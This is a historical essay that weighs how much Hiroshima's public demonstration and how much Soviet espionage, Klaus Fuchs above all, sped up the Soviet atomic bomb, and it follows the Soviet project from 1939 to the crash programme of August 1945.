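# The Soviet atomic bomb after Hiroshima: how much the proof that it worked and how much espionage sped it up

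## What building an atomic bomb required, and what a follower could learn from others

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The war with Germany had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and left European Russia in ruins. In August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would find enough uranium, the historian David Holloway said in a 2018 interview (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). People still disagree about how so damaged a country built a bomb so soon. Some credit the American bombs, which proved to the world that such a weapon worked, while others credit Soviet spies, above all Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, the American design laboratory in New Mexico.

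*How Oppenheimer's atomic bomb secrets were really stolen by Soviet Russia* (Walton, 2023) says that spies had delivered the secrets of the bomb to the Kremlin by the end of the war, and that the Soviet device of 1949 was a replica of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Many American scientists of the late 1940s believed instead that the bomb had only one real secret, that it could work, and that Hiroshima had given it away. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, disagreed with the scientists. He thought a country starting from scratch would have to reinvent many practical industrial techniques, and that written information about them would save it time.

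In replies to readers of *Why spy?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) points out that the scientists were arguing that secrecy could not preserve an American monopoly forever, while Groves wanted secrecy to make a rival's bomb slower and more expensive to build. They could both be right. But how many years the Soviet Union gained is a question about delay, which was Groves's concern, and the answer depends on what the work consisted of.

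### Fission, two materials and two bombs

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. In Berlin in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium broke into lighter elements when they bombarded it with neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch then worked out how much energy each split released. A splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, and if enough of these split further nuclei, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction. A nuclear reactor keeps this reaction steady to produce heat, while in a bomb it grows so fast that it causes an explosion.

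Over 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs, according to *The Manhattan Project*, Fehner and Gosling's (2012) history for the US Department of Energy. Uranium-235, a lighter variety, can sustain one, but it makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. A bomb builder therefore has to produce fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and each is made by a different route.

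Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to uranium-238, the more common variety, so engineers have to separate the two by their slight difference in mass. The Americans tried several methods, including pushing uranium gas through porous barriers, which lighter molecules pass through more readily, and bending streams of charged particles in a magnetic field.

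The plutonium route starts in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium through two steps of radioactive decay. The chemist Glenn Seaborg identified the element in February 1941. Plutonium differs chemically from uranium, so a chemical plant can extract it. This avoids having to separate near-identical atoms, but it requires large reactors, plenty of uranium to feed them, and a factory that can process intensely radioactive material.

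The choice of material also affects the choice of bomb. The simpler type, the gun design, fires one piece of enriched uranium into another. Scientists at Los Alamos found that this would fail with plutonium because the chain reaction would start too early and the bomb would fizzle. They turned to the implosion design, in which explosives compress a plutonium core. They trusted the gun design enough to send it to Hiroshima without a full test. They were less sure of implosion, so they tested it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the explosion code-named Trinity, before the United States used it on Nagasaki. A follower, a state or firm that tries to reproduce what another has already achieved, can avoid building enrichment plants by using plutonium, but it must then solve a much harder design problem. Stolen information about implosion therefore helps a follower on the plutonium route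 a great deal, but is of very little use to one that has enriched uranium.

### Where the money and the labour went

The Manhattan Project, as the American programme came to be called, was mostly a construction and manufacturing job. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, a table drawn from the official history, gives a total of $1.89 billion to the end of 1945. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the site of the enrichment plants, took 63 percent of it, and Hanford in Washington State, where the plutonium reactors stood, took 21 percent. Los Alamos took 4 percent. (Fehner and Gosling give $2.2 billion for the whole project by the end of the war. A monthly tally from the same official history reaches that sum only in December 1946, and stands at about $1.9 billion a year earlier.)

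The workforce followed the same pattern. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) cites a once-secret personnel report showing that employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, with a couple of thousand people at most at Los Alamos and its related sites. Turnover was so high that the project made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, of which Wellerstein estimates some 485,000 came before the end of the war. The Soviet effort grew to a similar size. Official figures from 1951, cited by Holloway, show over 600,000 people involved in one way or another, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it.

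Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, quotes the remark and gives wartime Germany as an example. German physicists were behind on several matters and wrong about others, but their understanding was not far off. However, Germany never had an industrial programme to turn that understanding into fissile material.

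Fuchs and the other famous spies at Los Alamos worked in a part of the project that received only four percent of the money. That share alone is not enough to judge how much they mattered, because an inexpensive task can hold up an expensive one, and the work at Los Alamos might have solved a problem that would otherwise have stopped the whole project.

### Five things a follower can gain

Arguments about Hiroshima and the spies often go wrong because "information" can mean several different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguishes sharing specific data, such as a blueprint, from sharing general ideas, and both from merely drawing attention to a promising possibility. It adds that showing a nuclear bomb is possible can make it likelier that someone else will succeed in building one. An existence proof is public evidence that something can be done,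 without an explanation of how. The bombings of August 1945 were both an existence proof and a show of power, and "the demonstration" below refers to them in both senses.

For the Soviet case it helps to divide the gains five ways and to ask which of them each source could supply.

| What the follower gains | From a public explosion | From an official publication | From a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that the goal is reachable | Yes, beyond doubt | Yes, once an explosion backs it up | Only if the government believes the spy |
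| Knowledge of which routes worked | Very little | Yes, in outline | Yes |
| Technical details | No | Few, after censorship | Yes, where the spy has access |
| A check on its own results | Crude | Limited to what is in print | Yes, number by number |
| A motive to hurry | Strong | Some | Weak unless leaders feel the threat |

Knowing that a goal can be reached matters most when the attempt is very expensive. Before 1942 nobody in Washington could say whether a bomb was possible, and the Army then put hundreds of millions of dollars into unproven processes. After Hiroshima, every government knew that a bomb could work before deciding whether to spend the money. A spy could report this earlier, but the report might be planted, whereas the destruction of a city could not be faked. When a British study concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, Lavrentiy Beria, the head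 of the Soviet secret police, suspected disinformation, according to Holloway.

An explosion reveals almost nothing about which methods worked, knowledge that can save a follower years. Groves paid for three methods of enrichment as well as the plutonium reactors, and spent a further $27 million on heavy water plants in case graphite failed as the material that slows neutrons inside a reactor. A follower who knows that graphite worked can skip the heavy water plants. The American government released a good part of this knowledge on 12 August 1945, in the official account by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Smyth (1945) says in the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* that secrecy forced many omissions. But the report has chapters on plutonium production and on two ways of separating uranium, and its last chapter, available online as the Nuclear Weapon Archive's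 *Chapter XIII. General Summary*, states that production plants of several different types were in operation.

Groves, Oppenheimer and the physicist Ernest Lawrence all checked the text for technical details that could help a bomb builder, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know*. Wellerstein judges that the physics left in was not very secret anyway, while the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering know-how were left out. Only spies could pass on what was left out. Fuchs told Moscow about the property of plutonium that rules out the gun design, and Soviet physicists could not have measured it themselves because they had no plutonium. But what spies could report depended on where they worked. Wellerstein notes that the Soviet Union had some stolen information on making fissile material but still had to solve most of the problems itself.

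A follower can check its own results against those of others. Scientists who have calculated a quantity can compare it with a stolen figure. If the two agree, they can move on, and if not, they know where to look for a mistake. Even a public explosion allows a rough comparison. The Soviet physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov had watched the American tests in the Pacific in 1946, and after the Soviet test Beria drove over to ask him whether the explosion had looked the same.

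The last thing a follower could gain was a motive to hurry, which is not technical information. In May 1945 Soviet intelligence already knew a great deal about the American bomb, yet Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet research, were asking for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. The demonstration gave him a sense of urgency that the spies' reports had not, and that more drawings from Los Alamos probably could not have.

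### What it means to say that espionage saved two years

The atomic spies together "may have saved" Soviet scientists about two years, according to some estimates cited in a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists. Such claims are common, and they imply more than is obvious at first.

Such a claim is a counterfactual. It means that if there had been no spies but everything else had been the same, including Hiroshima, the Smyth Report, Stalin's orders and the supply of uranium, the first Soviet test would have come in about August 1951. It is therefore a claim about when the whole project would have finished. Saving one laboratory two years of work may have moved that date by much less, or not at all.

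Planners of large projects handle the difference with the idea of a critical path. *Ten Best Practices*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines it as the longest path, in time, through the sequence of activities. This path determines the earliest date the project can end, so a delay anywhere along it delays the whole project. Tasks off the path have some slack, or "float", and can slip by that much without delaying the project.

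Take an invented bomb project with three tasks. Making the fissile material takes 48 months. Designing the bomb takes 30 months, and a separate team does it over the same period. Assembly and the test take 2 months and cannot begin until both the material and the design are ready. The test then comes at

max(48, 30) + 2 = 50 months.

The critical path runs through the material and the test, so the design could finish 18 months late without delaying the test. If a spy brings the designers a drawing that cuts their work from 30 months to 12, the test still comes in month 50. If the spy instead brings the chemists a process that cuts their work from 48 months to 42, the test comes in month 44. A secret that took 24 months off the material would bring the test forward by only 18, because the test would then have to wait for the design.

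Help with the design can still bring the test forward. Suppose the designers needed only 30 months because they had a stolen drawing, and would have needed 54 without it. Without the drawing, the design would have been the critical path, and the test would have come in month 56. The theft therefore spared the designers 24 months of work and brought the test forward by 6. A historian who finds that Soviet designers were ready before the plutonium was has shown that the date did not depend on their speed in the project as it ran. To know how much time the stolen design saved, the historian must also estimate how long they would have taken without it.

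The savings from different sources need not add up either. In a hypothetical case, the Soviet Union needs 4 years after August 1945 with both the demonstration and the spies, 6 with the demonstration alone, 10 with the spies alone and 11 with neither. The spies then save two years if the demonstration happens and one year if it doesn't, because stolen information is more useful to a crash programme than to a small laboratory. In such a case, there is no correct percentage of the credit to assign to each.

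Wellerstein thinks the time saved by espionage is so hard to estimate because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen material and redid the work themselves. Much of the benefit must have come from avoiding mistakes, which would leave no record in the archives.

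## 1939 to July 1945: Soviet spies deliver, but the project stays small

Soviet physicists learned about fission from the scientific journals in 1939 and started work on it straight away. Most of those who later built the Soviet bomb came from the Leningrad Physico-Technical Institute, which Abram Ioffe directed, or from an institute that had split off from it. Igor Kurchatov had led a nuclear physics group at Ioffe's institute since 1932. Around 1940 two of his younger colleagues, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits without a neutron hitting it. According to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025), Kurchatov insisted on a control experiment, so they repeated the measurement at night in a Moscow metro station to rule out cosmic rays.

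The Soviet theorists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton worked out the conditions for a chain reaction in a series of papers between 1939 and 1941, some of which went unpublished because of the German invasion. One of the unpublished papers estimated that a bomb's critical mass, the smallest amount of fissile material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, was a matter of kilograms rather than tons. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Zeldovich and Khariton built on a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee from Germany working in Birmingham, who had wondered whether he ought to publish it. In 1940, Peierls and Otto Frisch used the same paper to reach the same conclusion in secret for the British government, so both countries owed a crucial estimate to open publication.

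Historians differ on how strong Soviet nuclear physics was. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory, consider it equal to the work of the best laboratories in the world. They quote Petrzhak's opinion that, but for the war, Soviet physicists might have achieved a chain reaction before 1942. A reviewer of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1995, thought the field was not very strong and its members were frustrated because discoveries came so fast in the West and reached them so late. Petrzhak's date also looks optimistic because a reactor takes many tons of uranium, and the Soviet Union planned to produce only about half a ton of uranium salts in 1941.

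That last figure comes from the chemist Vitaly Khlopin, who chaired the Uranium Commission that the Academy of Sciences set up in July 1940. Physicists in Kharkov had proposed a uranium bomb to the defence ministry. One of them, Viktor Maslov, bypassed the experts and argued in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) that the pure science was advanced enough to begin accelerated practical work. Khlopin gave the military his opinion in April 1941, in a secret letter that the Wilson Center Digital Archive publishes as *Conclusion of Radium Institute of Academy of Sciences* (1941). He agreed that a chain reaction was possible in principle and estimated that it would take kilograms of pure uranium-235. But nobody had yet produced one, and he called practical use a more or less distant goal. He thought the bomb proposal had no real basis and contained much fantasy.

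Khlopin's letter shows that a bomb did not seem near even to those who knew how little material it needed, because that material was hard to get. He still thought the Kharkov group's designs for centrifuges, which separate uranium-235 by spinning, deserved a trial, and he knew from reports that Americans and Germans were working hard on the problem. After Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, most Soviet physicists switched to war work.

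### The British report and the decree of September 1942

In July 1941 a British committee of physicists, code-named MAUD, told its government that a uranium bomb was feasible, perhaps within two or three years. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent, was private secretary to Lord Hankey, the minister whose committee supervised the British work. He passed the report to the Soviet embassy in London, and it reached Moscow in October. That same month Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, briefed President Roosevelt on the British findings, and Roosevelt told him to explore them. Holloway says nobody in Moscow acted on the report. Kurchatov did not see it until October or November 1942.

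Vladimir Barkovsky, an intelligence officer in London at the time, remembered a slightly warmer reception. At a reunion of Soviet nuclear veterans, he said that scientists and some officials in Moscow had welcomed the British advice and that only Beria was not interested (Reed and Kramish 1996, *Trinity at Dubna*). Even if he was right, their welcome did not lead to any work.

Before the MAUD report reached them, Soviet physicists had worked out for themselves that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium-235. They lacked the British research on fast neutrons, a detailed proposal for separating the uranium, and an estimate of how long the job would take. They also did not know that the British government, while fighting for survival, considered the job worth starting. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that before the secret reports came in, it was generally assumed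 that nobody could develop such a weapon in the foreseeable future.

Flerov reached a similar conclusion without help from spies. He noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics, inferred that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. Historians can't tell whether his letter would have been enough on its own. By then Moscow also had reports about German work on a bomb, which reached Stalin by a separate route.

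On 28 September 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, Stalin signed an order to resume the research. The Wilson Center Digital Archive publishes it as *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), although the committee was Stalin's Soviet war cabinet. Stalin wanted a report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible, but he did not order anyone to build a bomb. For this report, the Academy of Sciences was to set up a nuclear laboratory and separate enough uranium-235 for physics experiments, and a factory in Kazan was to build one laboratory centrifuge.

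Even this work went slowly. In February 1943, officials sent Vyacheslav Molotov, the member of the leadership then responsible for uranium, a progress report that the Wilson Center Digital Archive publishes as *Report of Secretariat of Council of People's Commissars of USSR* (1943). The laboratory existed, at least on paper, but the separation apparatus was still only a design and the centrifuge was months late. The ministries had not handed over two lathes, because the Academy had forgotten or failed to send the request form.

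Molotov also had trouble finding someone to lead the work. He recalled in his memoirs that Pyotr Kapitza, one of the most famous Soviet physicists, told him that the country was not ready and that the atomic bomb was not a weapon for this war. Kurchatov, who had spent the first months of the war protecting ships against magnetic mines, also doubted whether the project made sense in wartime. An order of 11 February 1943 nevertheless put him in charge and gave him until 5 July to report on whether a bomb was possible. His Laboratory No. 2 was founded on 12 April 1943 with about ten members, according to Scientific Russia. Kovalchuk and colleagues list its initial equipment, including one gram of radium, 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and 30,000 rubles.

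### What Kurchatov found in the stolen papers

Kurchatov's written assessments are the best evidence of what the spies added in these years, because he compared their material with Soviet work point by point. After reading the MAUD report and other papers, he wrote to Molotov on 27 November 1942 that the bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought, and that the report was plainly the work of very good physicists. He also asked for a special committee, headed by Molotov and including leading scientists, to run the project. Stalin created such a committee nearly three years later, after Hiroshima, and put Beria in charge of it.

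Kurchatov then wrote two letters by hand to the deputy premier, Mikhail Pervukhin, in March 1943. Khariton and Yuri Smirnov quote both in an essay excerpted by the online library Libmonster. On three points in the first letter, dated 7 March, the stolen papers served mainly as a check on Soviet results. Kurchatov noted that the gun design was "not at all new to Soviet physicists", since Flerov had suggested much the same thing. The papers' figure for the neutrons released by each fission agreed with his own laboratory's measurement. He was also pleased to learn that Frisch had confirmed the discovery of spontaneous fission.

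The stolen papers surprised Kurchatov by showing that British scientists preferred diffusion, the porous-barrier method, for separating uranium isotopes. Soviet physicists had expected the centrifuge to be better. According to *Employees of the Institute of Metal Physics of the Ural Branch*, the physicist Isaak Kikoin directed the first work on both methods in 1943, and in July of that year Kurchatov asked Molotov for a diffusion machine. The stolen information had added diffusion to the work on centrifuges, which guarded against a wrong choice but required people and equipment that Kurchatov was short of.

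The larger change came in Kurchatov's letter of 22 March. He had noticed what he called fragmentary remarks in the intelligence papers, suggesting that a reactor might turn uranium-238 into something that could replace uranium-235 in a bomb. He then went back to articles that American physicists had published in *Physical Review* in 1940 and saw in them a new direction for the entire project, the plutonium route. The articles had been public for more than two years. The spies supplied a hint from which an expert could tell which part of the open literature to take seriously.

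Speakers at the veterans' reunion gave intelligence more credit than that. Reed and Kramish heard that it had delivered detailed information on plutonium's characteristics in early 1943, though one speaker dated this to 22 March and another to June. Kurchatov had only fragments to go on when he wrote his letter of 22 March, so the details probably arrived later.

Kurchatov rated the material highly. He told Pervukhin that it had allowed his project "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem", as quoted in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). But he also found some of its conclusions doubtful or poorly supported, and security rules forbade him to tell most of his colleagues where it came from. He proposed promising lines of research in meetings without explaining how he had chosen them, which protected the spies but meant that his colleagues had to repeat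 much of the work. Many of them admired his scientific intuition, and some believed that another Soviet group must be working on the same problems.

### Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass at Los Alamos

For the first two years or so, most of what Moscow knew about the American project came through Britain. The historian John Earl Haynes calls 1941 to 1943 barren years for Soviet state security, later the KGB, in the United States. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), he says Moscow sent its New York station a list of prominent scientists to recruit, but every approach failed. This was partly because Stalin had recalled and shot most of the service's senior officers in America during the purges of the late 1930s, and only one experienced man remained early in 1941. Soviet military intelligence, a separate service, did better and had a few sources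 inside the project, including George Koval.

This changed with Klaus Fuchs, who was already a Soviet source in the British project when Britain sent him to New York in late 1943 to work on separating uranium by diffusion. From February 1944 he met a courier, the chemist Harry Gold, and gave him information on that research. He stopped coming to meetings after the Americans moved him to Los Alamos, and for several months his controllers did not know where he was.

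From Los Alamos, Fuchs reported that plutonium has a high rate of spontaneous fission, which rules out the gun design. He also explained the implosion method, and in June 1945 he described the plutonium bomb in detail. Soviet scientists had only predicted that plutonium would be fissile. They had begun to collect traces of it for study after starting a small cyclotron, a particle accelerator, in September 1944.

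Two other sources at Los Alamos worked on the same bomb. Theodore Hall, a physicist who had graduated from Harvard at eighteen, looked for a Soviet intelligence contact while on leave in the autumn of 1944 and had some trouble finding one. His former college roommate later travelled to New Mexico to collect his information on the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, an army machinist posted to Los Alamos by chance, made models for the explosive part of the implosion system. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him through his wife. Greenglass could describe the parts that passed through his workshop but not explain the physics.

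Haynes considers a senior physicist, a junior physicist and a machinist an ideal combination, because each could expose errors or lies in the others' reports. The Soviet government feared planted information, so this cross-checking was more useful to it than extra pages from Fuchs. The other two spies told Soviet scientists little that was new, but they made Fuchs's reports easier to believe.

Moscow learned less about the factories. Russell McNutt, an engineer whom Rosenberg had also recruited, helped design a diffusion plant for Oak Ridge from an office in New York. His controllers wanted him to move to the site, but he refused because he had a family and had invested in a summer resort in upstate New York. Barkovsky said the Soviets had contacts at both Oak Ridge and Hanford, but that it was virtually impossible to steal the practical details of reprocessing reactor fuel or working the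 metal. The list of known spies is probably incomplete, because the military intelligence archives are still mostly closed.

In early July 1945 Vsevolod Merkulov, the head of state security, informed Beria that several reliable sources expected the Americans to explode their first atomic bomb that month, probably on the 10th. The typists had left blanks for the most sensitive words, and someone filled them in by hand. Editors' notes in the National Security Archive's *Letter from the USSR People's Commissar for State Security* (1945) suggest that Beria may well have told Stalin before Stalin left for the Potsdam conference on 16 July, the day of the actual test. The inference rests on the original letter being missing from Beria's files, but nobody had searched Stalin's files for it.

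It is less clear whether Moscow also knew that the Americans meant to use the bomb. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Fuchs had reported that they would drop it on Japan if the test succeeded. But Merkulov did not mention Japan to Beria, and Holloway said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Soviet leaders knew of such a plan. He believes Hiroshima surprised Stalin.

### A project of a thousand people

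By mid-1945, Soviet intelligence had obtained the choice of routes to a bomb, key properties of plutonium, a description of the bomb and the approximate date of the first test, but Kurchatov had very few resources to act on this information.

Kurchatov's laboratory had 100 people in 1944, including support staff. In July 1943 he had asked the government to accumulate 100 tons of uranium over the next two years. In April 1944 the State Defense Committee ordered a pilot plant to produce half a ton of uranium metal that year, and gave the laboratory 4 million rubles. In 1945 the whole country had about five tonnes of uranium and few known deposits. Even individual scientists were hard to get. In 1943 Kurchatov asked Pervukhin to help release one physicist, Veniamin Kelman, from the army, but Kelman didn't get out until December 1945.

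In September 1944, after spending a month on 3,000 pages of new intelligence, Kurchatov bypassed Molotov and complained to Beria. He wrote in *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1944) that other countries had concentrated scientific and engineering power on uranium on an unprecedented scale, while the situation at home remained "completely unsatisfactory". In the fuller text that Kovalchuk and colleagues print, he added that raw materials and isotope separation were in the worst state, and that other organizations were making no progress because they had no single leadership and underestimated the problem.

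On 3 December 1944 the State Defense Committee made Beria responsible for the uranium work, and the pace picked up. In the spring of 1945 engineers began to design a reactor to produce plutonium. But Holloway calculates that the whole Soviet project employed only about 1,000 people in early 1945, perhaps fewer. Others have estimated that the failed German project was roughly the same size. The Manhattan Project had employed more than a hundred times as many people the summer before. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov requested about 400 more people, including support staff, but they were still planning essentially for laboratory research.

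During the war, the Soviet leaders decided to keep the possibility of a bomb open, and they spent about as much as that required. Kovalchuk and colleagues write that the leadership had clearly identified the bomb as a long-term strategic priority in those years, but this is hard to reconcile with the letter from Kurchatov that they reproduce.

### Why did the leaders hold back?

The war may be enough to explain why the project stayed small for the first two years. When the MAUD report arrived, German armies were driving towards Moscow, and a weapon that might exist in three years could not stop them. A bomb project also needed the same engineers, metals and machine tools as the army. Even so, Stalin authorized some work in September 1942.

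A shortage of resources explains the project's small size less well as the war goes on. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the same month Beria and Kurchatov made their modest request. The Soviet Union was still moving half a million troops east to fight Japan, but it was just as ruined in late August, when Stalin gave the bomb first claim on its resources. Those resources had hardly changed over the summer, so a shortage of them cannot explain why the project stayed small until August and then grew so fast.

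Many accounts instead blame Beria's fear of disinformation. An intelligence officer wrote to a colleague that Beria had from the beginning suspected a plot to lure the Soviet Union into "huge expenditures of resources and effort on work which had no future". According to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*, Beria warned the scientists, even after the decision of 1942, that if the material proved to be a deception, "down you all go into the cellars". He had some reason to wonder whether it was a trap, because the material from the agents in Britain was so good.

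But this fear probably no longer held the project back in 1945. By then the reports came from several people in two countries, Kurchatov had tested many of them against Soviet physics, and Beria had taken over the project. Moscow was already telling its New York station in early 1942 to make the uranium bomb a leading target, which would be odd if Beria, the service's chief, had thought the whole subject a hoax. Still, asking spies for more took far fewer resources than building factories, and Beria may have believed the reports enough to do the first but not the second. Some of the evidence for the fear also comes from intelligence officers, who had good reason to say that they had done their part and their chief had ignored them.

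That leaves doubt about the bomb itself. Leaders might have doubted that it would work, or they might have failed to see how much it would matter if it did. In 1941, when Khlopin was calling practical use a distant goal, they had good reason to doubt that it would work, and they still had some reason until July 1945, because nobody had exploded one. A failure to see the bomb's importance is harder to document, but it better fits the last weeks before Hiroshima. Stalin probably knew by mid-July that a test was imminent, and at Potsdam Truman told him of a new weapon of unusual force. Stalin may have talked there of speeding up the Soviet work, but the major reorganization came only after the bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Speakers at the 1996 reunion thought that Stalin had not understood the bomb's political meaning until then, and Carnegie Quarterly says the same of Beria and Molotov.

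Holloway's *Stalin and Intelligence* compares Stalin's handling of the atomic reports with his refusal to heed warnings of a German attack in 1941. In both cases he kept his distance from what the intelligence services told him. This nearly led to disaster in 1941, but the chapter's abstract judges him "undoubtedly correct" on the atomic reports. Waiting does seem right for 1942, when a crash programme would have taken resources from the front for a weapon that could not have arrived in time. The case for waiting is less convincing for 1944 and early 1945, because Kurchatov was by then asking mainly for uranium. Finding ore takes years, no spy could supply it, and every later step in making plutonium depended on it. An earlier search might have brought the first Soviet test forward more than any document from Los Alamos did.

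### What spies achieved without a demonstration

These years are the closest thing to a test of what espionage alone could do for the Soviet project. Moscow had excellent sources and able scientists to read their reports, but there was not yet any public proof that a bomb worked. Intelligence helped start a small project and pointed it towards plutonium, but it did not secure the mines, factories and workers that a bomb required.

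The trial is a poor one in some respects. The Soviet Union was fighting Germany for all but three months of it, so we can't know what the same reports would have achieved in peacetime. It also ended just as the intelligence was about to become much stronger. If the Americans had tested their bomb in July and then kept it secret, Soviet agents would have reported that it worked, instead of that it was expected to. Stalin might then have ordered a crash programme, though judging by his record up to that point, he would probably have taken longer to do so than he did after Hiroshima.

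Secrecy also limited the effect of the reports. Kurchatov could not show them to the ministries that were neglecting his requests, or even to most of his own physicists. A mine director or factory manager who thought uranium unimportant had no way to learn otherwise. In August 1945, newspapers gave all of them the same information at once, with no source to protect.

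## August 1945 to January 1946: Hiroshima and Stalin's crash programme

President Truman told Stalin about the bomb on 24 July 1945, at the end of a session of the Potsdam conference, where the Allied leaders were discussing postwar Europe and the war with Japan. He was deliberately vague. James Byrnes, his secretary of state at the time, explained in 1958 that they had not wanted Stalin to grasp the bomb's full potential, in case he hurried into the war against Japan. By Byrnes's account, the exchange took no more than a minute. The National Security Archive quotes this account in its publication of the July 1945 intelligence letter.

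Nobody has found an official record of the conversation, and the witnesses disagree about it. The State Department's *Editor's Note* gives four versions. Truman wrote that he had "casually mentioned" a new weapon of unusual destructive force, and that Stalin was glad to hear of it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against the Japanese. In the version Byrnes heard from Truman on the drive back, the president told Stalin about a bomb and said he planned to use it very soon unless Japan surrendered. Admiral William Leahy gathered from Truman that Stalin had no idea what he was being told. Churchill, watching from about five yards away, thought Stalin seemed delighted.

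Holloway gives two more witnesses' accounts in his interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, remembered Stalin saying only "thank you", and Stalin's interpreter remembered him nodding without speaking. The accounts also disagree about who interpreted. Fehner and Gosling write that Truman walked over without an interpreter, Byrnes remembered an American one, and Churchill saw one on each side. Truman does not use the word "atomic" in any of the four versions that the State Department collected.

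Truman wrote on the back of a photograph (Truman Library, *Crowded Meeting Room at The Potsdam Conference*) that Stalin "didn't realize what I was talking about!" Truman was almost certainly wrong, because Stalin had signed orders expanding the Soviet project and had probably heard from Beria that a test was due that month. But Holloway knows of no good evidence for when Stalin learned that the test had succeeded.

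Stalin's next step is also uncertain. Three members of the Soviet delegation at Potsdam, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, Molotov and the diplomat Andrei Gromyko, recalled in their memoirs that he talked of speeding up the Soviet project. In the version the Nuclear Museum quotes, he said of the Americans, "They simply want to raise the price", and added that Kurchatov would have to hurry. The historian Gregg Herken, interviewed by Pruitt for History.com, states as fact that Stalin immediately ordered the project to speed up. The reviewer of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books was more cautious. He had met a Russian historian who claimed to have overheard the order as a junior official at Potsdam, but the historian's own book contained many serious errors.

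The memoirs agree closely enough that Stalin probably did say something of the kind. But according to Holloway, Stalin did not change the timetable for attacking Japan, even though the head of operations on the Soviet general staff learned at Potsdam that the Americans had a more destructive bomb. If Stalin had expected the new weapon to end the war within weeks, he would have had a strong reason to attack sooner.

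### How Hiroshima surprised a man who knew about the bomb

Stalin had a great deal to lose if Japan surrendered early. At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt had promised him southern Sakhalin, the Kuril Islands, and ports and railways in Manchuria in return for joining the war. Stalin did not trust diplomacy to deliver them and thought his army had to take the territory first, according to Hasegawa's *What role did the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki ... play in Japan's decision to surrender* (2023).

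The Soviet attack on Japan was due on 10 August. After Hiroshima, Stalin brought it forward by 48 hours, which Holloway attributes to his fear that the war would end without him. American Heritage gives a larger change because, according to Truman's diary, Stalin promised on 17 July to enter the war on 15 August. That was only what he told an ally he distrusted, so two days is the safer figure. Either way, Stalin hurried after the bombing on 6 August, not after Truman told him of a new weapon on 24 July. This is the best evidence that he learned something from the destruction of a city that he had not learned from Truman or Soviet agents.

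The size of the explosion may have been part of the surprise. The intelligence letter of July 1945 was within a week of the correct test date, but it predicted a force equal to only 5,000 tons of TNT. Its editors put the actual force at 15,000 to 20,000 tons.

On the evening of 8 August, with Soviet troops already in Manchuria, Stalin discussed the bomb with the American ambassador, Averell Harriman. The American notes, published as the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between W. A. Harriman and Stalin* (1945), show him calm and curious. He thought the bomb might give the Japanese a pretext to replace their government with one that could surrender. He said his scientists had told him it was a very difficult problem, and that they had tried and failed to solve it. When he remarked that it must have been very expensive, Harriman told him it had cost over two billion dollars. Harriman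 also said that for a long time no one had dared to think the bomb would work, and that the Americans had only known for certain a few days before Truman spoke to Stalin.

Stalin was very unlikely to tell Harriman, the American ambassador, that he had an active bomb project and spies at Los Alamos, so his use of the past tense proves little. But two days after Hiroshima, Harriman had confirmed to him that even the bomb's builders had been unsure it would work until July, and had told him roughly what it cost.

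In private, Stalin took the bombing as a move against the Soviet Union. Holloway says in American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that the bomb looked unnecessary to Stalin because Japan was going to lose anyway. Stalin concluded that the Americans meant to deprive him of his gains in the Far East and make him more pliable in Europe. Hasegawa's research in American, Japanese and Russian archives suggests that Stalin was partly right. Hasegawa thinks Truman used the bomb mainly to force Japan to surrender, but also wanted the surrender to come before the Soviet Union could enter the war.

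### The decree of 20 August

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee issued the edict that created the crash programme. Many of its thirteen points dealt with problems Kurchatov had reported to Beria a year earlier, when no single body was in charge and other organizations neglected his requests.
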